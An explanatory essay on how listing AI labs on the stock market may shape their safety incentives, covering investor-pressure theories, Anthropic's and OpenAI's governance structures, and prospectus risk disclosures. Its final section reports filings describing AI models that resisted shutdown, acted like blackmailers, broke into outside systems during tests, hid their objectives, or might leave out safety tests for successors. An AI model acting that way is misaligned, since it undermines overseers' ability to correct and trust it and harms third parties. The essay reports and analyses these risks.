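In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. The clean option is better for society because it yields $100, compared with $90 for the polluting option after subtracting the damage. A shareholder would vote for the clean option if she gives harm to others more than five-sixths of the weight she gives her own money.

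A bidder who cares only about money can get around that vote. Suppose he offers shareholders $120 for the whole company and says that anyone who refuses will get only $110 if he wins. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, so she sells even if she would have voted against his plan. If the bid succeeds, she gets $120 instead of $110, and if it fails, she can buy her shares back at the old price of $100. The bidder then makes the company dirty and earns $30. A board that expects such a bid may choose the dirty option first to keep control.

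Nobody has a similar incentive to clean up a dirty company, because a buyer would have to pay $150 for it and it would be worth $100 once it was clean. Hart and Zingales concluded that, without restrictions, listed companies would give much less attention to the harm they cause than privately held ones would.

Hart and Zingales also thought the problem "may be less serious than it once was". American law now makes it hard to punish shareholders who refuse an offer, and companies' takeover defences usually force a bidder to win a vote. A hostile bid is even less likely at the newly listed labs, because Musk controls SpaceX and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect most of its board. Drift could still happen if directors and fund managers believe that the law requires them to maximise profit, which Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.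 Directors of a public benefit corporation have less reason to believe this, because their duties are wider.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, then argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had protected themselves from the wrong people. They had limited the power of ordinary shareholders but given large financial stakes to employees and computing suppliers, whom a lab can't easily replace. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders".

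The main example in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is the attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale completed a few months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and investors had considered marking their shares down to zero after the firing. But employees may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had handled the matter badly, and the paper acknowledges that its account is partly speculative. The episode still shows that people with a financial stake could overrule a mission-focused board at a company with no stock market listing.

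The chapter considers paying staff with shares that depend on safety results. Someone would have to measure those results, and shares that staff receive after three years give them little reason to avoid a danger that appears after ten. Another proposal is debt that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Few investors would buy such debt, and a private company can't easily reach the ordinary savers who might. A listing could help by letting people who care about more than profit put money into a lab.

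Protecting a mission from investors has its own risks. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. The only earlier case they found was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, where they argue that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A single case from another industry is weak evidence about AI labs, but a mission's guardians can clearly make mistakes too.

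### When silence is bad news

A company with good news usually wants to share it, so investors have reason to be suspicious of one that says nothing. Suppose they know only that a lab's test results make it worth between zero and $100 billion, with every value equally likely. If all labs kept quiet, investors would value each at the average, $50 billion. Any lab worth more would then publish its results. The silent labs would now be worth $25 billion on average, so those worth more than that would publish too. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call the process "unravelling", and *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) traces it to work by Viscusi, Grossman and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981.

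This reasoning makes disclosure laws unnecessary only if investors know that the lab has results and can check what it publishes, and if publishing costs the lab nothing. If publishing instead costs each lab $15 billion because rivals learn from it, labs worth less than $30 billion keep quiet, and investors value a silent lab at $15 billion. A lab worth exactly $30 billion ends up with $15 billion whether or not it publishes. Silence is still bad news on average, but a silent lab could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to almost $30 billion.

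The cost of disclosure also varies between companies, and outsiders can't see it. According to *Random Disclosure Costs*, it may depend on whether a company's customers could easily leave and whether competitors could copy its technology. So when a lab withholds information, investors can't tell whether it has bad results or a valuable secret. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses this kind of cost to explain why managers publish some of what they know and withhold the rest.

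Safety results can be especially useful to competitors. A lab that warns that its model can break into computer systems also tells rivals that such a model is possible, a problem reflected in the title of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that anyone who disclosed a risk before fixing it could face legal trouble and, without protection, might suppress what they knew. Some favoured publishing the broader lessons but giving full details only to trusted technical bodies.

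A stock market listing could lead a lab to disclose more or less. It brings in more investors who might punish the lab for withholding information, and the penalties for false statements make the lab's claims more believable. But it also adds shareholders who can sue, and the lab may have legal reasons to say nothing new during the quiet period.

Unravelling works only if the audience cares about the result. A danger that falls entirely on third parties might not lower a lab's share price, so investors would have no reason to punish silence about it. They might even welcome evidence that a model is dangerous, because it shows how capable the model is. Other audiences, such as customers, staff and governments, may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI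 and xAI were still private. Most efforts to manage AI risk were voluntary at the time.

### Why investors might make a lab more careful

Customers don't want a product that embarrasses or harms them, so a lab that wants profit has some reason to make its models safe. Trout finds that this market pressure works better for accidents that hurt customers than for those that hurt third parties. The pressure weakens when buyers can't judge safety for themselves, and concern for reputation restrains a company less when competition is stronger.

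Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled how far customer demand would lead an AI provider to invest in safety. The provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI model to answer customers. It first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. Only the firms pay directly for accidents, but the provider benefits from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

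The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, which is good for that firm but adds nothing to the industry's total. With two firms selling similar products, Tsoy's formulas can produce a safety level about 29% above the one that maximises industry profit. (This assumes a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles.)

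The provider may spend too little on safety, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose it charges by subscription and has half of the bargaining power, and the usefulness of its safety data to customers grows with the square root of the amount. As long as customers do some safety training themselves, the formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Customers would gain by paying it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. The provider spends more on safety when it charges by subscription than when it charges by the token (the small unit of text that models process), because per-token charges discourage use.

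Frontier labs are mostly in the provider's position, so the result is less reassuring for them than for the businesses they supply. Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. The model also has no stock market. It describes any lab that maximises profit, and investors matter to the extent that they push a lab to do so.

Investors who own shares in many companies have another reason to want a lab to be careful. As Hart and Zingales note, they care about the total value of their holdings rather than that of any single company. In the earlier example of a 1% risk of $10 trillion in harm, suppose $4 trillion of the harm would fall on other listed companies. An investor who owned the same fraction of every company would count an expected loss of $57.5 billion across the market, instead of $17.5 billion, so the $30 billion safeguard would be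 worth buying. A listing makes this kind of ownership easier, since index funds can buy the shares. But these investors need enough votes to influence the lab, and the value of their portfolios doesn't reflect deaths or damage to people who own no shares. They might also prefer weaker competition between the labs they own, which would raise prices.

Insurers could help with risks that shareholders ignore. Trout says an insurer turns a rare future loss into a regular premium, which it can lower for careful companies. It can also inspect a company or refuse to cover it. Insurers sometimes fund safety research too, as American car insurers do through a joint institute that publishes crash ratings. But insurance can make companies careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Companies also have little reason to insure against losses they could never pay anyway. Trout therefore recommends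 requiring frontier labs to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that they own together. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund the research. No insurer could pay $10 trillion, so even compulsory cover would leave part of a loss that size uninsured.

Having more money might relieve the pressure. Stein argued that a company with large cash reserves can ignore the share price more easily because it doesn't need to sell new shares soon. Trout cites studies in which companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. But reserves help only if they are large compared with what the company plans to spend, and Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed what it raised in November. If every lab raises more, the money may only speed up the race. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier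 Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that competition can distort a lab's view of the costs and benefits of safety, and favors antitrust rules that make it easier for labs to cooperate.

### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most clearly on which safety work a lab would cut first. Under short-term pressure, it would cut tests that outsiders can't see, including ones that would help customers next year. If external costs are the main problem, it would keep the tests its customers care about and neglect those that protect other people. Safety spending could fall by the same amount in both cases, so an outsider would need to know what the money was spent on to tell which theory fits.

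Price changes are harder to interpret because investor pressure can push prices up or down. Stein noted that a manager under pressure may set prices too high, because low prices win loyal customers but reduce current profit. The same manager may cut prices too far in a temporary slump to keep profit steady. Aghion and Stein (2008) add that investors can switch between wanting growth and wanting profit margins. A lab could therefore lower prices one year and raise them the next under pressure from the same shareholders.

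| Theory | Control | Disclosure | Releases | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term pressure | Managers seek cash reserves and protection from takeovers | Little detail on safety spending | Earlier, if a launch would lift current profit | Higher if investors want margins; lower if they want growth |
| External costs and limited liability | Listing alone changes little | More on risks to the company than on risks to outsiders | Earlier, if most of the possible harm falls on outsiders | Too low to cover harm to outsiders |
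| Amoral drift | Profit-minded shareholders, staff or suppliers gain influence | Weaker or vaguer safety commitments | Fewer delays for the public's benefit | Closer to whatever earns the most |
| Voluntary disclosure | No clear prediction | Good results published; bad or commercially useful ones withheld | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Reputation and customer demand | Large customers gain influence | More on the faults customers care about | Later, if faults would drive customers away | Higher for safer models |
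| Diversified owners | Large funds vote for caution | More pressure to report risks to the wider economy | Slower across the industry | Higher, if labs compete less |
| Insurers | Insurers set conditions for cover | More to insurers, perhaps not to the public | Later, if a model fails the insurer's conditions | Higher, to cover premiums |
| Plentiful capital | Founders can refuse investors' demands | Less need to impress investors | Less rushed, unless rivals also have more money | Lower, if the lab can afford to wait for profit |

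## Who controls the company: charters, share classes and votes

Investors can put pressure on a company's managers by selling their shares or by voting for directors who will overrule or replace the managers. Voting works only if their shares carry enough votes, which depends on the company's charter, the founding document it files with a state. Many technology companies now have *multi-class shares*, some of which carry more votes, or different voting rights, than the ones the public can buy. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are all structured to give outside investors very little say. Their governing documents show who would win a dispute, though nobody has yet used most of the powers in them.

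### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes while it was private. By August 2026, the company was preparing to give them some to help protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They had little other protection, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, reportedly owned only about 2% of the company (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

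The charter that took effect with the listing has five classes of stock, which Anthropic described on the cover of its S-1.

| Class | Holder | General vote | Special power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Usually becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes |
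| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Owning a large part of Anthropic therefore brings little power. Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. The seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, but the Class F share gives them a majority of the vote.

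Amazon and Google can still apply pressure through contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public copy. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, it might lose some of this funding as well as the sales. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Only $10 billion of Google's funding remained available after Google bought shares in November.

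### When everyone else opposes the founders

Imagine a resolution asking Anthropic to publish the result of every failed safety test. The founders oppose it and every other shareholder supports it.

Votes in favour = at most 49.9%

Votes against = at least 50.1%

The resolution fails. The founders' Class A shares would widen the margin, but the founders could sell them all and still win, as long as the Class F share remained in force. Selling more stock to the public would not weaken their control either, because new Class A shares do not dilute the 50.1%, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic warned buyers in the S-1 that they generally could not affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

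Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, so no single founder controls it, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven. Dario Amodei has some additional votes because two charities gave him irrevocable authority to vote their shares.

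If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For instance, three founders might support a merger, three oppose it and one abstain. If 70% of Class A votes went against the merger, 70% of the Class F votes would too, and the merger would fail. While the Class F share exists, the public could decide a general vote only when the founders are split in this way.

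The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders would decide how it votes, so if only three remained, two people could control 50.1% of the vote. Each founder can also name a ranked list of successors, which Dina says is confidential, so investors buying shares today do not know who might later help vote the founders' share.

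### When founders and employees oppose the trust

The founders' majority elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. According to Zinner, one of those four seats has an extra approval requirement, so the trust may not be able to elect a board majority on its own.

The trust influences Anthropic by choosing directors and giving advice. It can't manage the company or set its strategy. The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, and they choose new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

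None of the four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, was, but he left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Experienced outsiders may be better at spotting a badly run company than at judging whether a particular model is safe to release. The trustees can appoint directors with technical knowledge, but the Class T share's voting rights don't require them to.

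Now imagine that the four trust-elected directors want to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive and the other three do not.

Votes to dismiss = 4

Votes to keep = 3

He loses his job. The founders can't reverse this by electing new directors in a general vote, because their 50.1% applies only to the three other seats.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders have another route, which is to overrule the trust with the support of the employees, who hold Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report, had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. In the dispute over Amodei's job, four founders could commit the Class F share, and the employees would decide the outcome.

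The size of the required employee majority matters a lot. If half of the employees' votes were enough, a popular chief executive could probably survive any attempt by the trust to remove him. If the founders needed 80%, just over a fifth of the votes could protect the trust's decision.

Employees lose their Class E stock if they leave for a competitor, so only people who still work with the founders would decide. They can't profit from Class E stock, but many also own ordinary shares that could fall if Amodei left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, described in the last section, warned that employees with large financial stakes could weaken a lab's commitment to its mission, and Anthropic has given this group a formal vote. The vote might protect the mission if staff care more about safety than investors do, but it would be least reliable when a safer choice would cost staff a lot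 of money.

Investors had more power over the trust before the listing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of them could end it. The law professors Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's partly because investors had this power. If it survived the listing and depended on the general vote, outside investors could no longer use it without the founders' support.

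### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

OpenAI's board had even stronger formal powers in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit arm, chose their own successors and answered to no shareholders. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had no seat on the board. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

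Nobody could outvote the directors, but the staff revolt described in the last section forced them to take Altman back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

The evidence is mixed on whether this was a case of investors overruling a board that was worried about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board. In its March 2024 summary of the review, OpenAI said that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's behaviour had not required his removal. It also said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued that a lab's self-governance cannot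 reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. OpenAI and the former directors both have a stake in the dispute.

In a similar dispute, Anthropic's founders and employees could use the charter, so they would have less need to threaten a walkout. A formal vote could at least make the dispute less chaotic, and it would give staff an option other than accepting the trust's decision or destroying the company.

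### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity misuses its assets. OpenAI's ordinary investors had no comparable public duty to protect the nonprofit.

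Under the structure adopted that October, the OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the company but appoints all of its directors and can remove them. Microsoft owns slightly more, but its stake does not let it choose any directors. Anthropic's trust has less power over its company's board than the Foundation has over OpenAI's, because it elects only four of seven directors.

OpenAI also made commitments to the two attorneys general in return for their not opposing the restructuring:

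- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release.
- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

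Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh shareholders' returns against other interests, but under the first commitment, OpenAI's directors may not consider those returns when deciding questions of safety. They still have to decide which questions are about safety. One director might see a plan to release a model a month early as a commercial decision, while another might see it as a safety decision.

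The committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can also block a single release, while Anthropic's trust would have to work through directors. But the foundation and the company started with almost the same board, and Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on both. OpenAI promised to have at least two such directors within a year, including him. Two directors can question decisions, but they can't outvote colleagues who also oversee the business.

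The commitments depend on officials continuing to insist on them. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, citing other reasons, so his prediction remains untested. Investors could still influence the structure before the listing by offering less for the company.

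### Elon Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX uses a more familiar arrangement. SpaceX's S-1 describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Musk had about 82% of the votes after the listing. With ten votes a share, a founder needs surprisingly little stock to keep control. If one person owned all of the Class B shares and none of the Class A shares, he would have a majority of the votes once Class B made up more than one-eleventh of the total:

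Founder's votes = 10 × 1/11 = 10/11

Everyone else's votes = 1 × 10/11 = 10/11

Anything above one-eleventh, or about 9.1%, breaks the tie. SpaceX also lets Class B holders elect a majority of the board on their own. Musk could therefore hold less than half of the total vote and still choose most of the directors, as long as he held most of the Class B votes.

Both SpaceX and Anthropic count as "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules. This lets them avoid some requirements that other listed companies must meet, including having a majority of independent directors. SpaceX said it intended to use the exemptions.

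The main difference between the two companies is that SpaceX has nothing like Anthropic's trust. No independent group chooses directors who could remove Musk. He also moved the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his enormous pay package at Tesla. The shareholder who brought that case owned nine Tesla shares. (Delaware's highest court restored the package in December 2025.)

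Such a small shareholder might not be able to sue directors in Texas. A 2025 state law lets listed companies set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the stock for shareholders who bring a *derivative suit*, a claim against directors on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in SpaceX was worth about $53 billion at its listing price. This limit is separate from SpaceX's arbitration clause, which makes it harder for investors to sue together over their own losses. Texas also lets companies restrict shareholder proposals to investors who hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes.

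Musk's xAI shows how easily a controlling founder can change a company's legal purpose. xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. Musk was criticising OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI had outside investors but was still private, so the change did not depend on a stock market listing.

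Anthropic would find it harder to do the same. Under Delaware's default rule, directors must propose dropping public benefit status before shareholders can approve it by majority vote. The founders could supply the majority, but they would first need support from the board, and the trust elects most of its members.

### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its law requires directors to balance different interests but does not specify how much weight to give each one. Courts generally accept the directors' decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

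The duty therefore permits directors to put safety first but seldom requires it. Directors could satisfy the law by delaying a profitable model for six months because they thought it was dangerous, or by releasing it immediately because they thought delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

People harmed by an AI system can't use this duty to sue the directors, because only shareholders can enforce it. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The listing changed this threshold enormously at Anthropic:

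Before listing = 2% × $965 billion = $19.3 billion

After listing = $2 million ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

Two hundred shareholders with $10,000 of stock each could now meet the requirement to sue, so listing clearly made Anthropic more accountable in this respect. The practical effect may be small, because such lawsuits have been extremely rare and no Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for striking the wrong balance. A shareholder could also sue claiming that the directors had given profits too little weight.

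Investors may respond to the duty by paying less for the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some would, particularly if the company's public purpose caused another dispute like the one with the Pentagon. Strong demand for the listing gives little sign that many investors saw this as a serious problem. They may have expected the mission to help the business or to make little difference.

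### What outside shareholders have achieved by voting

Shareholders of listed companies can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so directors can ignore them even if they pass. Investors have used them to ask the large technology companies for more information about AI. The 2024 votes give some idea of how much support such proposals are likely to get.

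| Company | Proposal in 2024 | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 18% |
| Alphabet | Stronger board oversight of AI | 7% |
| Meta | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 17% |
| Amazon | New board committee on AI | 10% |
| Microsoft | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

All five proposals failed. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes can't pass there. The 17% support at Meta was more than two-fifths of the votes outside his control, so the raw figure greatly understates the discontent. Alphabet's founders also have extra votes.

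This explanation doesn't work for Microsoft or Amazon, where each share carries one vote. The proposals there lost because most other investors opposed them or followed management's advice. Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the 2024 season. Votes like these so far provide little evidence for the theory that diversified owners, such as funds that own the whole market, will push for caution.

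The proposals also mostly concerned misinformation, data and board committees, so they would not have stopped the release of a dangerous model. The proposal at Microsoft, which came from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, won more support than the others. Investors may be more willing to back a narrow request about data, whose use could lead to expensive lawsuits, than a broad request about harm to society.

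Getting a shareholder proposal onto the ballot became less certain in November 2025, when the SEC said it would stop giving substantive answers to most companies that asked whether they could leave one out. That let companies make more of these decisions themselves. Federal rules require someone who holds $25,000 of shares to own them for a year before submitting a proposal. A person who bought that amount in Anthropic's listing would therefore normally have to wait until November 2027, and the founders could still defeat the proposal with their votes alone.

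### Whether founder control protects a mission

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This argument has some merit, because a hostile bidder can't buy control from the public, and shareholders angry about a delayed release can't vote for directors who would speed it up. The founders could also refuse a profitable contract without worrying that investors would replace them.

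But extra votes don't remove a company's need for money, so a falling share price would still hurt Anthropic and its staff. The founders also have a lot to lose. At the offering price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would still leave about $4 billion. Extra votes let the founders resist pressure from investors, but have little effect on whether they want to.

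Founders might weaken the financial temptation by giving away their shares, and the Class F share lets them do this without giving up power. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could part with 98% of his or her shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Critics of multi-class shares usually see this gap between ownership and control as a danger, because decision-makers lose little money when they make bad decisions. The same gap could help a company with a public mission, because founders with less money at stake may find it easier to give up profit, although they would also lose less from ordinary mismanagement.

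Data on share returns can't settle the question. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that listed that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with two or more classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

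These figures suggest that giving founders extra votes has not usually been disastrous for investors in the early years. The extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand more control and still find buyers for their shares. The benefits may also fade. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, found that seven or more years after listing, companies whose insiders could keep their extra votes forever traded at a large discount to those whose insiders' extra votes would expire. Anthropic's arrangement falls between the two, since it has no fixed end date but depends on at least three founders staying involved.

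None of this shows whether founders kept a promise that cost shareholders money, which the mission argument requires. Musk controlled xAI and dropped its public benefit status. Anthropic's founders have kept their company's status through a listing, but they have had their new votes for less than a month. A dispute in which safety and profit clearly conflicted and the trust disagreed with the founders would be a more informative test. The trust would have its best chance of prevailing if the staff were also unhappy with the founders. If founders and staff both stood to gain from releasing a disputed model, they could combine their votes to overrule the trust.

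## What prospectuses and annual reports say about AI risk

People who bought Anthropic shares in November got almost no control over the company, so they had to rely on what it told them. Nearly 30% of its S-1 filing is *risk factors*, which describe what could make the investment lose value. They take up 69,800 words (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*) out of about 240,000 (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*), and would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Facebook, now Meta, used 15,600 words for its risk factors when it listed in 2012, and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400.

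SpaceX's risk factors are shorter than Anthropic's, although they had to cover rockets and satellites as well as its chatbot, Grok. They take up about 38 pages of its S-1, starting on page 26. Anthropic's fill 93 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report. An earlier draft that Reuters saw in September had about 80, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Anthropic may have added pages because of events that month, or because SEC staff asked for more. Outsiders can check whether the staff did so once the SEC publishes its comments.

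### Anthropic's warnings about its own models

The most quoted warning is about the survival of humanity. In its SEC filing, Anthropic reported concerns, inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It thought this especially likely if people misused or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a lot of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed Anthropic's full sentence, which contains no probability or date.

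Anthropic was more specific about its own research. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warned that a *misaligned* model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine this work, put weaknesses into company systems or the training of later models, or escape the company's control. For example, a model that helps write safety tests for its successor might leave out the test that would reveal a flaw they share. The successor would then pass and could help test the model after it.

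Anthropic also plans to do more of this. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that AI systems improve the next generation of AI systems, and it told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. Investors therefore can't treat misaligned models in research as a remote danger that the company is trying to avoid.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If it does, a good result in a future safety test will be weaker evidence of alignment than the same result today.

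Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown. Four of its models also got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also said its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

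Investors learn more from these admissions than from a statement that something "could" happen, because the admissions would be false if the events had not occurred. The rule against describing a past event as hypothetical, which the SEC enforced against Facebook, encourages companies to make such admissions.

In its passage on insurance, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Because shareholders have limited liability, the victims or a government would have to bear any losses that the company and its insurers could not pay.

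### The Pentagon and other political risks

In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

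Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation in September, and by the time of its investor filing Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever won, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

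Most of the warnings about AI concern harm that Anthropic's models might cause. In the Pentagon dispute, however, the threat to the business came from the company refusing to allow certain uses of its models. Harmful models and a company's caution can both cost shareholders money, so both appear as risk factors. A reader therefore can't judge how careful a company is by counting its warnings.

Anthropic also warned about events outside its control. A serious accident at another lab could turn the public against the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. Local opposition to data centres' use of land, water and electricity could lead to new rules or charges. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks.

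The financial risks that Anthropic disclosed are less dramatic but may influence its behaviour more. Some of its computing contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, force it to repay debt early and threaten its access to computing. Anthropic also acknowledged that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If it held back a model because of a safety problem, it would presumably still owe the minimum payments, so creditors could make the delay expensive even if they owned no shares.

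### How two Chinese labs described their risks

Zhipu's prospectus covers many of the same subjects as Anthropic's but is much less specific about what AI models might do. The table compares the wording of some of the main warnings.

| Company | Risk | Possible or already happened | Safeguard or response | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI threatens humanity | Possible | "Appropriate safeguards", unspecified | None |
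| Anthropic | Models help people make weapons | Models have shown the ability; misuse is possible | Safeguards that detect and block misuse, but are incomplete | None |
| Anthropic | Models enter other organisations' systems | Happened during tests | Review of the models' behaviour | Four models |
| Zhipu | People misuse its AI, or the AI has flaws | Possible | Unspecified measures that may not always work | None |
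| Zhipu | Artificial general intelligence proves impossible | Possible | None | None |
| Zhipu | US export controls limit its access to technology | Happened in January 2025 | Compliance measures | Ten companies in its group |
| Zhipu | Computing becomes scarce or expensive | Possible | None | 1.55 billion yuan spent in 2024, or 71% of research costs |
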